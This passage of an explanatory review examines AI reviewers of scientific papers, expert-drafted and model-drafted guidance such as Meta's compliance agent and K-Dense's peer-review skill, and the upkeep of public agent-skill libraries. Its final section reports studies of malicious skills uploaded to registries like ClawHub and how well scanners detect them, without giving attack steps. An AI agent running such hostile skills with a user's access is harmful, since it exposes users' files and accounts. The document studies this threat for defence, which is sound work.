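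The combined measure probably makes the AI reviewers look better than they are. Their prompt limited them to five significant criticisms. The human reviewers had no limit and averaged about nine, so a careful reviewer who also listed typos lowered their own percentage. The best humans received 544 top ratings in total and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author would have found about twice as many good points in the best human's review, although a higher proportion of GPT-5.2's points were good.

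The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods (45 comments) and for reading the submitted code (28). In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the main equation with the algorithm and the code, and found that a reader could not tell which version of the method the authors had used. The scientist judging this review was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in the human reviews, and roughly four-fifths of those were correct.

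### Which weaknesses a field rule could fix

The AI reviewers had no field-specific guidance. Every model received the same prompt for every paper, from particle physics to ecology. The prompt listed six general criteria from *Nature*, such as validity, originality and clarity, and instructed the model to compare the authors' work with common practice in the field, without explaining what that practice was. The study shows which mistakes AI reviewers make without such guidance, but not how many of them guidance would prevent.

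Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about weaknesses into 16 categories. The five most common categories account for nearly three-quarters of the comments. The researchers did not test field rules as a remedy, so the last column is an inference from their examples.

| Weakness | Comments | Would a written field rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks a norm of the field | 54 | Often, if the model does not know the norm |
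| Makes harsh or unrealistic demands | 46 | Sometimes, if the rule can state what is feasible |
| Reports something as missing when the paper contains it | 37 | No |
| Repeats the other AI reviewers | 28 | No |
| Is vague or makes no clear request | 24 | No, but a required format might |

The clearest candidate for a rule comes from particle physics. GPT-5.2 criticized a paper from an experiment at CERN, the European physics laboratory, for not releasing the settings and calibration data that an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The physicist who judged the review agreed that the paper lacked them but called the criticism irrelevant, because CERN keeps this material internally and expects authors to share it only in exceptional cases. A rule could say:

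> In papers from CERN experiments, do not treat unpublished calibration data or fit settings as a flaw, unless the authors say they are releasing them. Do report a missing description of the method itself.

As with ripple-down rules, the expert stated the norm easily when faced with a particular mistake.

A rule would help less in a similar-looking example from ecology. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the main factors in a paper's statistical models explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in biodiversity, yet the authors used the models to project species losses of up to 89%. The ecologist replied that the AI "does not understand how hard ecology is" and that 36% was impressive. But the AI had acknowledged in its comment that low figures were common in this kind of analysis, and in the ecologist's opinion it gave that norm too little weight. A rule telling it to accept low figures might also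 hide a reasonable doubt about the global projections.

Unrealistic demands divide in the same way. One AI reviewer criticized a brain-imaging paper for using gene data from healthy donors to explain changes in patients. The scientist agreed with the point but said it couldn't be fixed because no equivalent patient data existed. A field rule could state that fact and have the reviewer ask for a sentence about the limitation.

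When GPT-5.2 reviewed a study of bacterial communities, it criticized the authors for leaving out an experiment that would have roughly doubled the laboratory work. The experiment would have supported a universal claim that, according to the scientist, the authors had never made. To avoid this mistake, a reviewer has to understand what the paper claims and decide whether more evidence is worth the extra work, a decision that nobody could write down before seeing the paper.

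Field rules would not prevent the reading errors. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a paper on air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript described the correction in an equation and several lines of text. Kim and colleagues think such errors happen when an agent summarizes its earlier reading to save space and loses details. The prompt already told the models to check that every criticism was correct and marked this step "Very Important", so another reminder seems unlikely to help. Software that searched the full manuscript again before the agent reported anything as missing might work better.

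Shared guidance could make repetition worse, because three AI reviewers using the same skill would all look for the same problems. Pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers already matched about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs from different people. Vagueness may be easier to reduce, because the prompt called for a claim and evidence but not for a recommendation to the authors.

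### Judgements that experts do not share

Rules about importance also require experts to agree on what is important. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms. The two agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% on whether it was significant, marginal or insignificant. One scientist's rule about what matters would therefore often conflict with a colleague's judgement.

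Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had the same difficulty when they built a test of research judgement. Experienced AI safety researchers compared study proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The final test kept only judgements the researchers reported strong confidence in, yet their estimated agreement on the 92 pairs of proposals was 77%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

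Baig and colleagues considered the discussions one of two steps that were important for reaching high agreement. This suggests that some of what experienced researchers know comes out only when they argue about a particular proposal. Better written criteria might still narrow the gap between the model and the researchers, but they could not settle cases where the researchers still disagree.

### K-Dense's peer-review skill

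K-Dense, a company that develops AI tools for research, maintains a free library of 163 scientific skills. Public Agent Wiki's *peer-review skill (K-Dense scientific-agent-skills)* reproduces version 2.2 of the library's skill for reviewing manuscripts. The skill is meant to help a human reviewer prepare a draft, who must then read the whole paper, verify every statement and rewrite the comments.

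Much of the skill's content comes from reporting checklists, which list the information that readers need to appraise a study. The best known is CONSORT, for randomized trials. Its 2025 version has 30 items, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and how many patients dropped out. The skill also covers PRISMA for systematic reviews, STROBE for observational studies, ARRIVE for animal research and several others. A script selects a checklist based on the study's design. The agent then marks each item as reported, partly reported, not reported, not applicable or not assessed.

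Under the skill, the agent may not turn these marks into a score. A trial with a serious design flaw can still report every item, and the paper on a sound trial may omit one, so the agent has to record omissions and assess the design separately. This limit comes from the checklists themselves, since CONSORT states that it is not a tool for assessing quality.

Every comment must have five parts. For an invented trial that measured each of 20 patients three times, one might read:

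```
LOCATION     Methods, paragraph 3
OBSERVATION  The analysis treats 60 measurements as independent.
CRITERION    Measurements from the same patient are related.
IMPORTANCE   The result may look more certain than it is.
REQUEST      Account for repeated measurements, or explain
             why independence is justified.
```

The required request could reduce the vagueness that Kim and colleagues' scientists complained about. The skill also requires any new experiment to be necessary for a central claim and proportionate to the study. That is good advice for avoiding harsh demands, although the model still has to judge what is proportionate. The skill warns against rigid rules, such as treating any sample below 30 as too small. But its guidance is mostly about medicine and biology, and GPT-5.2 could not have learned from it what CERN expects authors to release.

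Confidentiality restricts where people can use such a skill. According to the skill's notes, Nature Portfolio asks reviewers not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools. Before a review starts, a script checks that the user has declared permission from the journal or the author, but it cannot check whether the declaration is true.

Outsiders can propose changes to the library, and K-Dense decides which to accept. The licence also lets anyone edit their own copy. The skill lists the company as its author, so no individual scientist is named as responsible for its statistical advice. Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scientific Agent Skills* that K-Dense usually starts a skill from a language model's draft, which people then review and test for basic functionality.

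Kassis and colleagues also say that they have not tested whether the library improves scientific work. K-Dense has published its own benchmarks of several skills, but they say that these do not validate the collection. The automated checks cover things like file format and whether the scripts are valid code, but not whether a skill recommends the right procedure. The most informative test of the peer-review skill would be to repeat Kim and colleagues' comparison with and without it.

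### Checklists with an owner and a date

Reporting checklists are a useful comparison for review guidance because many people who did not write them have had to apply them, and because they have features that most skills lack. Each checklist has a named group responsible for it. Its title usually includes a year or version number, so anyone who finds a skill that still refers to CONSORT 2010 can tell that the skill is out of date. Companion documents explain the reason for each item, which MYCIN's rules did not do. Extensions cover special cases, such as trials of AI systems, without changing the main list.

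K-Dense's skill benefits from this. Its maintainers checked its sources on 23 July 2026 and recorded a ten-day-old correction to one checklist. They also replaced two old standards for genetic data with the newer one that had absorbed them. They could do this by comparing names and dates, without judging whether each item was still correct. The skill's copy will go out of date again unless somebody repeats the check.

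The checklists change slowly. The last two versions of CONSORT came out 15 years apart, and the basic STROBE list dates from 2007, while K-Dense has been releasing about ten new versions of its library a month. Infrequent updates suit rules about what a trial report should contain, because the principles of a good trial rarely change, but they would be far too slow for a rule that names a particular notification in Codex.

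Giving a checklist an owner and a date helps keep it current, but cannot make authors follow it. Kassis and colleagues say checklists such as ARRIVE exist because the same mistakes keep appearing in published papers, but give no figures for how much the checklists have reduced those mistakes.

A completed checklist shows only that the author filled it in. Somebody still has to compare it with the manuscript, and volunteer reviewers rarely have time to check 30 items. An AI reviewer could do that for every submission, and the task resembles the factual checks that BOSC's reviewers found most useful. The main danger is the reading error that the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study reported 37 times. The AI should therefore have to quote the relevant passage for each item it marks as reported, and a person should check each item it marks as missing.

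## Meta's compliance agent: drawing rules from experts with a model

In September 2026 Meta described a way to turn experts' knowledge into review guidance much faster than a committee, which can take years to revise a reporting checklist. Meta's AI agent answers compliance questions that come up in product reviews. When an expert corrects an answer, software drafts a change to the guidance, tests it and sends it to an expert for approval.

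Similar questions can arise in hundreds of Meta's product reviews. Experts spent days researching each assessment, and inconsistent assessments were a risk to the company. Meta does not name the area of compliance, and every figure about the agent comes from Meta.

### What the agent reads

A model first reads the company's documents and condenses them into more than 200 text files. If the agent searched the raw documents instead, it would have to work out the experts' reasoning again on every run and might not reach the same answer. Separate files called recipes hold the steps of each analysis. The examples below are invented.

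| File | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A test of whether the specialist knowledge applies at all | Does the feature use personal data? |
| Routing index | Which files to load for which kind of proposal | For location features, load the location position |
| Vocabulary | The company's definitions | "Precise location" means accurate to within 500 metres |
| Position | How the company interprets a question, and the limits of that interpretation | Showing precise location to other users needs separate consent |
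| Recipe | The steps of an analysis, with no facts about the field | List the data the feature uses, then load the position on each kind |

Each file lists the files it depends on and the files that use it, so software can trace what a change might affect. XCON's maintainers had no such record. The agent looks up material it needs less often, such as product specifications and old decisions, only when a case requires it.

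Like the kernel developers, Meta keeps facts separate from instructions. An early version of its agent had one long instruction file and searched all the sources on every run. After the team split the work into stages that load only what they need, the agent used about 80% fewer tokens per turn.

The agent pauses at set checkpoints so that an expert can confirm or correct its reasoning. If the evidence supports more than one reading, it asks the expert to choose.

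### How a correction becomes a lasting change

Suppose the agent approves a feature that infers users' location from their Wi-Fi network, and an expert objects that inferred location counts as location. The software first checks whether the agent could have reached the right answer from its files. If so, the agent's procedure is at fault; otherwise, the files lack some knowledge. Meta originally classified corrections by their form, treating any new information from an expert as a sign of missing knowledge. This didn't work, because an expert who supplies a fact may be exposing a faulty procedure.

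In this example the files don't cover inferred location, so a group of agents drafts the smallest edit that would add it. Another agent sees the edit but not the reasons for it, and looks for contradictions and cases the edit would break. An ordinary program checks for mechanical faults, such as references to files that don't exist.

The main agent then answers the original question again, with no indication that it is a test. A separate model compares the new answer with the expert's correction, without any information about what changed. If the answer passes, the agent answers a set of benchmark questions to check that the edit has not made other answers worse. An edit that fails either test goes back for another attempt. Finally, a human expert reviews the edit. If the expert approves it, the software adds the original question and the corrected answer to the benchmark.

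The stored question is a cornerstone case, and the process closely resembles ripple-down rules. The main difference is that pathologists chose the conditions of each new rule themselves, while Meta's experts correct an answer in conversation and later approve wording that a model drafted.

If Meta later changes its position on inferred location, the benchmark will reject the correct update until somebody changes the test's stored answer. Meta does not describe how it retires tests.

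If experts disagree about the right answer, the software flags the question for human discussion, but Meta does not say who takes part or who decides. Until the company adopts a position, two experts using the agent could choose different readings of the same question, which would preserve some of the inconsistency the system was meant to reduce.

### What the company's figures show

Meta reports that after three development sprints over six weeks, experts rated the agent's output useful "almost all the time" and assessments that had taken days took minutes. The software produced tested edits at a rate that had previously required full engineering sprints. Meta also reports "zero regressions" and that an expert can review an edit in 30 seconds.

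The lack of regressions is weak evidence that the edits did no harm, because the software sends back any edit that fails the benchmark, and an approved edit could still have spoiled answers to questions outside it. Meta doesn't say how many experts, assessments or corrections there were, and it gives no error rate. It says early versions often needed substantial rework, but it doesn't compare the finished agent with the same model working straight from the documents. The account is good evidence that a company can run this process, but it gives little evidence of how accurate the resulting guidance is.

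### What a model can draw rules from

According to Srinivasan and Menzies's *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), knowledge engineers in the 1980s expected only five to ten rules a day from each expert. In the paper's own study, which was mostly about choosing settings for complex software, a model drafted the rules and nine specialists then reviewed 61 drafts. They accepted 47, modified eight, rejected one and were unsure about five. Each specialist's first review fitted into an email of at most 19 lines, although nobody recorded how long it took to write.

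Two of the specialists reviewed the same eight drafts and produced different rules that performed equally well, so some disagreements between experts may not need settling. The reviewed rules put the model in the top group on seven of eight tasks, but a simple search program that used neither a model nor an expert did just as well.

A model can also interview the expert. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a model interview 46 adults for about an hour each and then tried to predict their answers to 25 dilemmas. Predictions from the full transcript were right 40.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% for a model that knew nothing about the person. Follow-up questions tailored to each person worked no better than fixed ones. For 85% of the errors they audited, the transcript contained nothing that pointed to the person's actual choice. The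 dilemmas were personal rather than professional, and the interviews covered general psychological themes, so questions about particular decisions might work better. *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a narrower use, in which the model asks an expert only about gaps and ambiguities in a written account of a business process. The expert then chooses which of the resulting rules to keep.

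Documents are easier to collect than interviews, but they may describe what people want instead of what they do. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules from coding agents' instruction files that specify which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) when they were written. A model that drafts guidance from such files would repeat these inaccuracies unless it also checked the code.

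Records of experts at work avoid this problem. Using them also fits the finding from GARVAN-ES1 that experts justify their conclusions instead of reporting how they reached them. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations that included expert teachers' replies to pupils' mistakes, and asked it to describe how the experts think. Novice tutors who read the model's guide wrote replies that scored about half a point higher on a ten-point scale than those of tutors who read a guide based on interviews with four experts. A guide that the model wrote without seeing the conversations did not have this advantage.

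However, the replies improved mostly in how caring they sounded, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o also did the scoring, although its ratings were checked against those of experienced tutors. An AI reviewer needs correct findings more than a kind tone, so the study supports the method but doesn't show that it would work for review.

### Extending a rule-based system

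A traditional rule-based program needs knowledge in a much stricter form. *LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues), presented at a 2026 AAAI symposium, describes using Claude 4.5 to add knowledge to OntoAgent. This program interprets text using a dictionary of about 30,000 word senses and a hierarchy of about 9,000 concepts, which took three decades to build.

The team gave OntoAgent a short text about replacing a fuse on a ship. It flagged six unknown words, two missing word senses and one phrase, "power panel", that it could interpret only vaguely. The program worked out from "Insert the fuse into the holder" that a "holder", one of the unknown words, must be something an object can go into. Claude searched for similar words, found that the dictionary treated "receptacle" as a container, and proposed defining a holder as a container used for holding. An automatic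 check then compared the definition with the constraints in the hierarchy. Nirenburg and colleagues describe these steps as a reconstruction and don't claim that the model worked this way.

Claude proposed nine dictionary entries and two new concepts, and all of them passed the automatic checks. These checks can show only that an entry is consistent with the rest of the hierarchy. For example, Claude based its entry for "fuse" on the concept of a circuit breaker, and a person would still have to check that the entry captured the difference between the two. The team did not measure accuracy or the time saved.

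OntoAgent can identify the words it lacks, so an expert knows where to help. A language model usually has no such signal when it is missing a local rule.

### Model-drafted criteria compared with experts' own

The closest 2026 comparisons concern rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an AI system's answers. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models could identify which answer people had preferred in each of 1,147 pairs.

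| Criteria the model used | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| None | 39–57% |
| Its own | 47–60% |
| Written by human annotators | 73–85% |

Each model was 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the human criteria than with its own. Generating more criteria, or revising them repeatedly, did not close the gap. One request was for a program that could convert every database query from one language to another. The human criteria required the answer to say that this was impossible. The model's criteria called for particular software libraries, so the model rejected the honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle every query.

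The test deliberately used difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer looked better. The models also had to write their criteria from the request alone, without past decisions or expert corrections to guide them. Past examples seem to help. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models wrote criteria more like experts' when they first saw criteria for similar questions.

Criteria drafted by newer models still don't fully match those of experts. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, took answers to 105 health questions and had a model edit them until they met every model-drafted criterion. The answers' scores on the experts' criteria rose slightly when Claude Opus 5 had drafted the criteria, and not at all when a smaller model had. But when the model edited answers to fail the drafted criteria, their scores on the experts'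 criteria fell substantially. Drafted criteria therefore seem more useful for catching bad work than for defining good work. This is fairly encouraging for AI reviewers, as long as nobody treats a clean report as proof of quality.

Even *Rubricon* (2026), which presents an automatic rubric writer, recommends that experts always review the results. It says this still saves an enormous amount of time compared with writing rubrics from scratch.

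### When the expert approves a mistake

An expert may approve a wrong rule because the draft is well written. For example, one drafted rule in Srinivasan and Menzies's study advised keeping one of a database's safeguards on to reduce the risk of turning another off. This sounds prudent, but an engineer rejected it, saying it made no sense. The study had no independent list of errors, so nobody knows how many of the 47 accepted rules were also wrong.

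Studies can measure this by planting errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's judgements of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct judgements. They caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the problems the system had missed.

Doctors did no better at reviewing AI-drafted messages. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

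It is less clear that fluent writing is to blame. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. In one experiment it describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were only categories, so people can defer to a machine without any persuasive prose.

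The first ten suggestions in that experiment were all correct, to establish trust. Meta's experts see an edit only after it has passed several tests, which may likewise make them less inclined to question it. Thirty seconds is enough time to notice a false sentence, but probably not to think of a missing exception. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work, because nothing in the draft points to it.

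Human review can still be very effective. *For the record*, a review of automatic note-taking in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But an expert checking a drafted rule has no equivalent of the speaker's words to compare it with. Careful review also takes time, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves.

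One remedy is to have experts decide several real cases before they see the drafted rule, and then compare the rule's results with their decisions. This would expose some omissions and rely less on the experts' attention to the wording. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) gives an example of such testing, based on an EU regulation, in which a change to the drafted rules fixed all six failing cases without breaking any others. Maintainers could also plant a few false rules among the drafts to measure how many the experts catch. Rejecting a draft should be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort.

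### What a company has that volunteers lack

Meta can pay its experts to correct answers and review edits, but Mason, whose kernel guides were mostly AI-drafted, has to hope that busy maintainers will volunteer to check them. Drafting with a model mainly saves time on writing, which makes the shortage of people to check the result more serious.

Meta also has records of past decisions and of experts' conversations with the agent, which supply material for rules and cases for testing them. Some volunteer projects have similar records, such as the kernel's history of bug fixes and BOSC's old abstracts. A general skill library usually has no such records, because its users work in many organisations and their reviews stay private.

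The third advantage is that a company has the authority to declare one interpretation its position and require everyone to use it. If two contributors to a public library disagree, they can each publish a skill, and users have to choose between them.

Someone with authority can settle a dispute and still get the answer wrong. Meta says its agent should consider company direction and business context as well as past positions, so its guidance may reflect commercial priorities along with expert knowledge. Management can also reduce reviewers' influence, and The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* reports that Meta has done so. Anyone can read the kernel guides and point out a mistake, but outsiders cannot inspect the agent's files.

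Companies may have volunteer-written guidance too. FAUN.dev's *How We Built an AI Second Brain for 60K Knowledge Workers* describes a separate Meta system with more than 63,000 installs and a library of skills written by its users. Unless Meta assigns someone to maintain each skill, these skills could go out of date just as those in a public library could.

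## Public skill libraries: growth, staleness and unsafe contributions

In 2026 public skill libraries grew faster than their users could check them. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, studied ClawHub, the registry for an open-source agent called OpenClaw. Over 91 days from March to June, its listings grew from 33,399 to 65,175. By June the boom was fading, and 78% of the listings had no stars or comments. Nearly all the listings named a publisher, but that does not mean anyone had agreed to be responsible for the skill's correctness.

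### Most reuse is a one-time copy

In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) traced what happens after someone adopts a public skill. They collected 18,463 skills with at least 20 installs each from the registry skills.sh, and 23,199 skills used in 5,876 software projects on GitHub. To find copies, they matched the skills by name and then compared the text. About 16% of the skills used in the projects came from the registry. The projects' developers probably wrote most of the others themselves, although the comparison would have missed any renamed copies.

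The researchers then focused on software engineering skills, which included 2,462 copies. Three-quarters of these matched the original almost word for word. Adopters who made changes mostly fitted the skill to their own project, much as hospitals had to rewrite the local parts of shared alert rules. One project, for example, took a skill for Android apps that relied on the code library Hilt and changed it to use Koin, which the project already had.

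Some adopters also removed the licence and the author's name, the only kind of content that people often deleted. A later maintainer may need this information to find out where the skill came from and whether a corrected version exists.

Corrected versions often existed. Projects never edited 53% of the copies after adopting them, and for 40% of those, the original had since changed. Where both the copy and the original had changed, 62% of the copies had diverged from the original instead of adopting the new version. In total, about 950 of the 1,210 copies whose originals changed did not receive the change. Some of the missed changes were probably trivial, and some adopters may have preferred their own wording. Even so, corrections in the registry do not reach most of the people who rely on a skill.

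These percentages cover a short period. Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025, and the project histories in the study end in May 2026, so most of the copies were no more than about seven months old.

### How often people update a skill

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, examined a larger set of skills on GitHub. They began with 296,051 candidate files and kept 84,200 skills with more than three commits (saved changes). Even in this relatively active group, 58.5% had changed fewer than five times since their creation, and only 4% more than 20 times. Most of the frequently changed skills came with scripts, extra documents or other material tied to a particular project.

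About 83% of the edits came within a week of the previous edit, and only 6% came after a gap of more than a month. Huang and colleagues suggest that authors adjust a skill quickly in response to early use until it becomes stable. But the same pattern would appear if authors lost interest after the first few weeks, so the dates alone don't show whether a skill is finished or abandoned. Digital's staff, by comparison, changed about half of XCON's rules every year because the company's products kept changing.

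Neither study counted abandoned skills or the people who maintain each one, but other research gives some indication. For *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues tried to download every skill listed by three registries in March 2026 and found that 21,800 no longer existed at the address given. The 125,928 skills they obtained through skills.sh belonged to 7,950 GitHub accounts, or about 16 skills per account. On a smaller registry, SkillsDirectory, the average was about 25. Some accounts belong to companies with many employees, so these are not counts of maintainers, but they make it unlikely that most skills have a dedicated maintainer.

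### Why the files grow

Gao and colleagues classified each edit to 444 skills and found that additions outnumbered removals by 2.7 to 1. When people first adapted a copied skill, additions and removals were nearly equal, because they cut material that did not apply to their project. In skills without a match in the registry, which projects had maintained over time, the ratio was 6.1 to 1. Maintainers mostly added checks, prohibitions and recommended practices.

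Gao and colleagues didn't test why this happens, but the reasons EasyList grows probably apply here too. Removing an instruction from a skill is even harder to judge than removing a filter rule, since the model may behave well for reasons unrelated to the instruction.

About 13% of changes to the most active skills that Huang and colleagues studied shortened the text, removed duplicates or deleted unneeded files. Only about 2% reorganized a skill, perhaps because reorganizing is more likely to break something. Few skills seem to get a full rewrite like the one that removed R1's redundant rules.

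Growth is also uneven. People rarely edited the instructions for handling failures or dealing with the user, so mistakes in them are likely to remain when a skill is copied or updated. In Huang and colleagues' study, only 35% of skills included instructions for the agent to check its results, and about half included instructions for what to do if something went wrong.

### Staleness without a warning

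A skill can become wrong without anyone editing it, because the software it describes changes. Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this "silent staleness" in *Repo2Skill-Evo*. The skill's description still matches the same tasks and the agent still loads it, but nothing in the file indicates that its advice applies to an older version of the software.

The researchers built a test from 105 software releases in 57 projects, most of them related to AI. For each release, they took an earlier version, not always the one just before it, and had two models each draft a set of skills for using it. An expert chose the better set, corrected it and checked it against the code. The researchers then compared the skills with the official record of changes between the two versions and marked every line those changes had made wrong. A script suggested lines to mark, and people verified each one.

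The researchers preferred releases with visible changes to commands, settings or file locations, and dropped any release that left all the skill lines correct. Every release in the test therefore made some guidance stale, so the study cannot show how often this happens in general. The median release invalidated 92 lines of the skills, and the worst invalidated 375.

One of the releases was version 2.3.0 of Flask, a popular toolkit for building websites in Python. Earlier versions had a setting that recorded whether a website was running in development or in public use. A skill called `app-env-config` explained how to use it, and version 2.3.0 removed it. The stale guidance appeared in several forms, as in this simplified illustration:

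```
Reference table   ENV: the environment the app is running in
Instructions      Read app.config["ENV"] to find the environment.
Script            os.environ["FLASK_ENV"] = "development"
```

An agent that follows the second line on the new version will probably get an error, because the setting no longer exists. The problem with the third line is harder to notice because the line still runs. A program can store a value under any name, but Flask no longer reads this one. An AI reviewer might not run anything. It could tell a contributor to add the missing `FLASK_ENV` setting, and the contributor could add it without either of them discovering that the advice was out of date.

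### How well agents repaired the skills

Duan and colleagues gave six models the old skills and the full record of code changes, and asked them to correct what had become wrong while leaving the rest alone. They scored the results by line:

```
recall     = stale lines changed / all stale lines
precision  = stale lines changed / all lines changed
score (F1) = 2 × stale lines changed / (all stale lines + all lines changed)
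```

Suppose the Flask skill has ten stale lines. An agent changes 12 lines, eight of which are stale. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 67%, which gives a score of 16/22, or 73%. Two stale lines remain, and the agent has altered four lines that the release had not made stale. The best model's average score was slightly below 73%.

| Model | Affected files it found | Precision | Runs that hit the 50-turn limit | Score |
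|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 75.7% | 1.9% | 69.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95% | 72.4% | 41.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 55.7% | 0% | 58.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 74% | 71.6% | 47.3% | 47.0% |
| Doubao-Seed2-pro | 53% | 73.3% | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 51% | 74.9% | 68.6% | 29.9% |

The models failed in different ways. MiniMax-M2.5 changed few lines that it should have left alone, but corrected less than a quarter of the stale ones. GPT-5.4 corrected about three-quarters of the stale lines, more than any other model, but on average changed nearly three lines for every stale line in the skills. Telling the models which files needed attention raised the average score on the 20 hardest releases only from 33% to 45%.

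An agent gets credit in the score for changing a stale line even if the replacement is also wrong. Duan and colleagues therefore had two models grade the finished skills on accuracy, consistency and similar qualities, and the two gave the best agent 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10. Labs have released stronger models since the test, so automatic repair has probably improved.

### What this means for automatic upkeep

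These results support using an agent to draft updates, but not to publish them unchecked. A person approving an update sees the lines the agent changed but not the stale lines it missed. Meta's experts have the same difficulty with omissions when they review a drafted rule. Running the agent several times does not solve this by itself. The strongest model's best of three attempts scored 76%, but the researchers could identify that attempt only because they already knew which lines were stale.

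The conditions were also easier than in real life because each agent received the exact changes and an instruction to look for their effects, whereas an ordinary skill's author may not know that a release has happened. If a skill recorded the software version it was written for, a program could at least compare it with the current version and start a check. Tabba's proposal to cite a source file for every claim in the kernel guides would narrow the search further.

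Keeping facts in one shared list, like XCON's component data, would also reduce the number of edits needed for the repair. The Flask skill stated the same fact in a table, in prose and in a script, so when one setting was removed, all three had to be edited.

None of this helps the many projects that keep their own copies of a skill. If an agent repaired the Flask skill in its public library on the day of the release, most of the copies would still contain the old setting. Automatic upkeep therefore has to run where people use the skill, or at least notify the projects that copied it.

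### Careless skills and hostile ones

Builders of expert systems rarely had to worry about hostile rules, because the rules came from employees and chosen experts. But anyone can publish a skill, and an agent may run its scripts with the user's own access to files and accounts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 community skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them.

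That figure includes deliberate attacks, careless programming and risky habits, because the researchers' scanner could not reliably distinguish them. Some of the mildest cases were skills that requested more access than they needed or did not specify which version of another program to use. About 5.2% of the skills had a problem in the most serious group, which the researchers considered strongly suggestive of malice. In a check against hand-labelled skills, the scanner was right about 87% of the time when it reported a problem.

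Confirmed attacks are much rarer in most collections. In January 2026, some of the same researchers took a larger sample of 98,380 skills from the same two registries. They confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about 0.16%, and attributed more than half of those to a single actor (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User*). Even this count may be too high, because when Yang, Ying and colleagues rechecked the 157, they agreed that only 95 were malicious (2026, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*). They judged the others to be harmless, risky without bad intent, or impossible to classify.

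In early 2026, attackers uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub in bulk. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) cites an analysis that counted 1,184 in one campaign, while *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report of over 800, roughly 20% of the registry. Many were near-duplicates. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that they reflected a few large campaigns. Only 193 were left after Yang and colleagues removed identical copies. The number of uploads is therefore a poor measure of how many different attacks a registry has to recognize, though it affects a user's chance of installing a bad skill.

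Authors who try to make their skills safer may not succeed. Huang and colleagues ran two scanners on skills before and after 876 edits meant to improve security. The number of serious warnings usually stayed the same, and fell after only 15% of the edits with one scanner and 11% with the other. This is weak evidence that the edits failed, because the scanners make many mistakes.

### What scanning catches

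Registries have mainly responded with automatic scanning. Holzbauer and colleagues compared three registries in March 2026, and Yang and colleagues list two that had no scanner.

| Registry | Controls | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Publishers log in through GitHub; the registry scans skills and stores its own copies | 46.8% |
| Skills.sh | No login for publishers; outside companies' scanners | 23.0% |
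| SkillsDirectory | Publishers log in through GitHub; the registry moderates submissions and scans them with over 50 rules | 6.0% |
| SkillsMP, skills.rest | No scanner | n/a |

The differences come more from the scanners than from the skills. Holzbauer and colleagues sampled skills that two scanners had both flagged and compared 2,887 of them with the software projects they came from. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Most of the warnings were probably false, although an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill, and the sample left out ClawHub. Yang and colleagues describe a scanner that blocked a phone-call skill for sending an access key to the service that had issued it, which is how such services normally identify a customer.

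Scanners also miss real attacks. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills across seven registries. Of these, 262 were previously unreported skills on ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, the three registries that already had checks.

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner never blocked a harmless skill, but it caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. Scanners that relied on fixed rules did well only on attacks like those their developers had foreseen, and expert systems were brittle in the same way. Adding a language model to one of these fixed-rule scanners raised its detection rate from 36% to at least 88%.

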